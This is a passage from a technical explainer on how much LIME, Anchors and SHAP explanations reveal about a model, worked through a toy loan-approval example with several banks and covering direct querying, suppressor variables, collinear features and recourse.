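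These scores are unrealistic, but they show how much information an explanation can lose. LIME reduces eight outputs to an intercept and three weights. A different kernel would distinguish these two banks but not some others.

Suppose the fourth bank approves every score of at least 1. The Anchors rule "permanent job, no missed payments" then has precision 1 at both the first and fourth banks. If the applicant lost her job, the rule would no longer apply to her, so a reader couldn't use it to predict that the first bank would refuse her and the fourth would still approve her.

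### Asking the model directly

Someone who can query the model can check the effect of losing the job directly instead of inferring it from an explanation. A single query on (0,1,1) returns 0 at the first bank and 2 at the fourth. An exact SHAP calculation for the loan model includes this query but averages the result with seven others. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend first defining the task and then querying the model repeatedly. They find that this simple approach can outperform many attribution methods.

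A narrow question takes few direct queries to answer. With 30 yes/no features, 30 queries are enough to find the effect of changing each feature alone. Checking every pair of changes takes another 435 queries, and every set of three another 4,060. By comparison, the earlier KernelSHAP example, with 1,000 coalitions and 100 background rows, needed 100,000. But trying every combination of changes to the 30 features would take more than a billion queries.

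Numerical features make an exhaustive search harder. Trying 11 values of income takes 11 queries, but trying every combination of 11 values for each of ten features takes about 26 billion. The analyst could also miss a sudden change between two of the values tried, unless they know something about how fast the output can change. They can instead use random queries to estimate how often a given kind of change reverses the decision. As with the stability rate, about 185 queries are enough for an estimate within 0.1 of the true share, but they may miss a rare, important combination.

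An analyst must also choose realistic changes. The query (0,1,1) describes someone with a pension and no permanent job. If no such person exists, the answer may be of little use to the applicant. The applicant may also be unable to query the bank's model. Explanations can still help someone who doesn't yet have a specific question. In the newsgroup example, LIME's weight on "Posting" gave the developers something to investigate, and they could then have deleted the word and queried the classifier again.

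Querying a model, however many times, can't answer questions about things other than its behaviour, such as whether a feature is associated with the outcome. *Explainable AI needs formalization* reports that SHAP and LIME both give credit to suppressor variables, which have no statistical association with the outcome but help a model correct another feature. Suppose a scale's reading is a person's weight plus a random error, and a second sensor records the error. A model that subtracts the second reading from the first gets the weight right. The second reading is unrelated to the person's weight, but changing it changes the model's output. An explanation that gives it credit therefore describes the model correctly but is misleading about what predicts weight.

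### When an explanation narrows down the possible models

How much an explanation reveals depends on what the reader already knows about the model. Of the 128 yes/no models that approve the applicant (1,1,1), only one gives her SHAP attributions of exactly 0.375, 0.375 and 0:

1. The attributions add up to 0.75, so the average output is 0.25 and the model approves two of the eight rows.
2. One of these rows is (1,1,1). Since the job and the record have equal attributions, the other row must have the same value for both, which leaves (0,0,0), (0,0,1) and (1,1,0).
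3. Approving (0,0,0) would give all three features equal attributions, and approving (0,0,1) would give the pension the largest. The second row is therefore (1,1,0), which gives the first bank's model.

The anchor is less informative here. Knowing that "permanent job, no missed payments" has precision 1 narrows the 128 possible models to 64, or to 34 if the reader also knows that no broader rule reaches the threshold. But if the model could output any numerical score, infinitely many models, including the fourth bank's, would fit even the exact attributions.

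Günther and colleagues call an explanation informative only if the models consistent with it form a simpler collection than the models that were possible before. They prove that neither SHAP's attributions nor anchors are informative about decision trees in general, and they derive the extra restrictions under which various explanations become informative. A developer who has limited the model to a simple form can therefore learn more from the same explanation than an outsider who knows nothing about the model.

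Correlated features add another difficulty. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) claims that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when features are collinear, and that the order of a collinear pair is effectively a coin flip. In the example of the first bank and the pension bank, when jobs and pensions always go together, the training data can't determine which of the two columns a model will use, or which one marginal SHAP will rank higher. The paper proposes averaging the attributions over an ensemble of models. This makes the ranking more stable, but the average no longer describes the particular model a bank uses.

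A similar conflict arises when people use attributions to decide what to change. No attribution method can always point towards a change that reverses the decision and also vary smoothly from one applicant to the next. Suppose a model refuses incomes between 40,000 and 60,000, approves all others, and applicants can change their income by up to 12,000. Someone who earns 41,000 can get approved only by earning less, so her attribution must point down, while the attribution for someone who earns 59,000 must point up. If the attribution varies smoothly, it must be zero at some income in between, and an applicant with that income gets no direction even though a change within her reach would get her approved.
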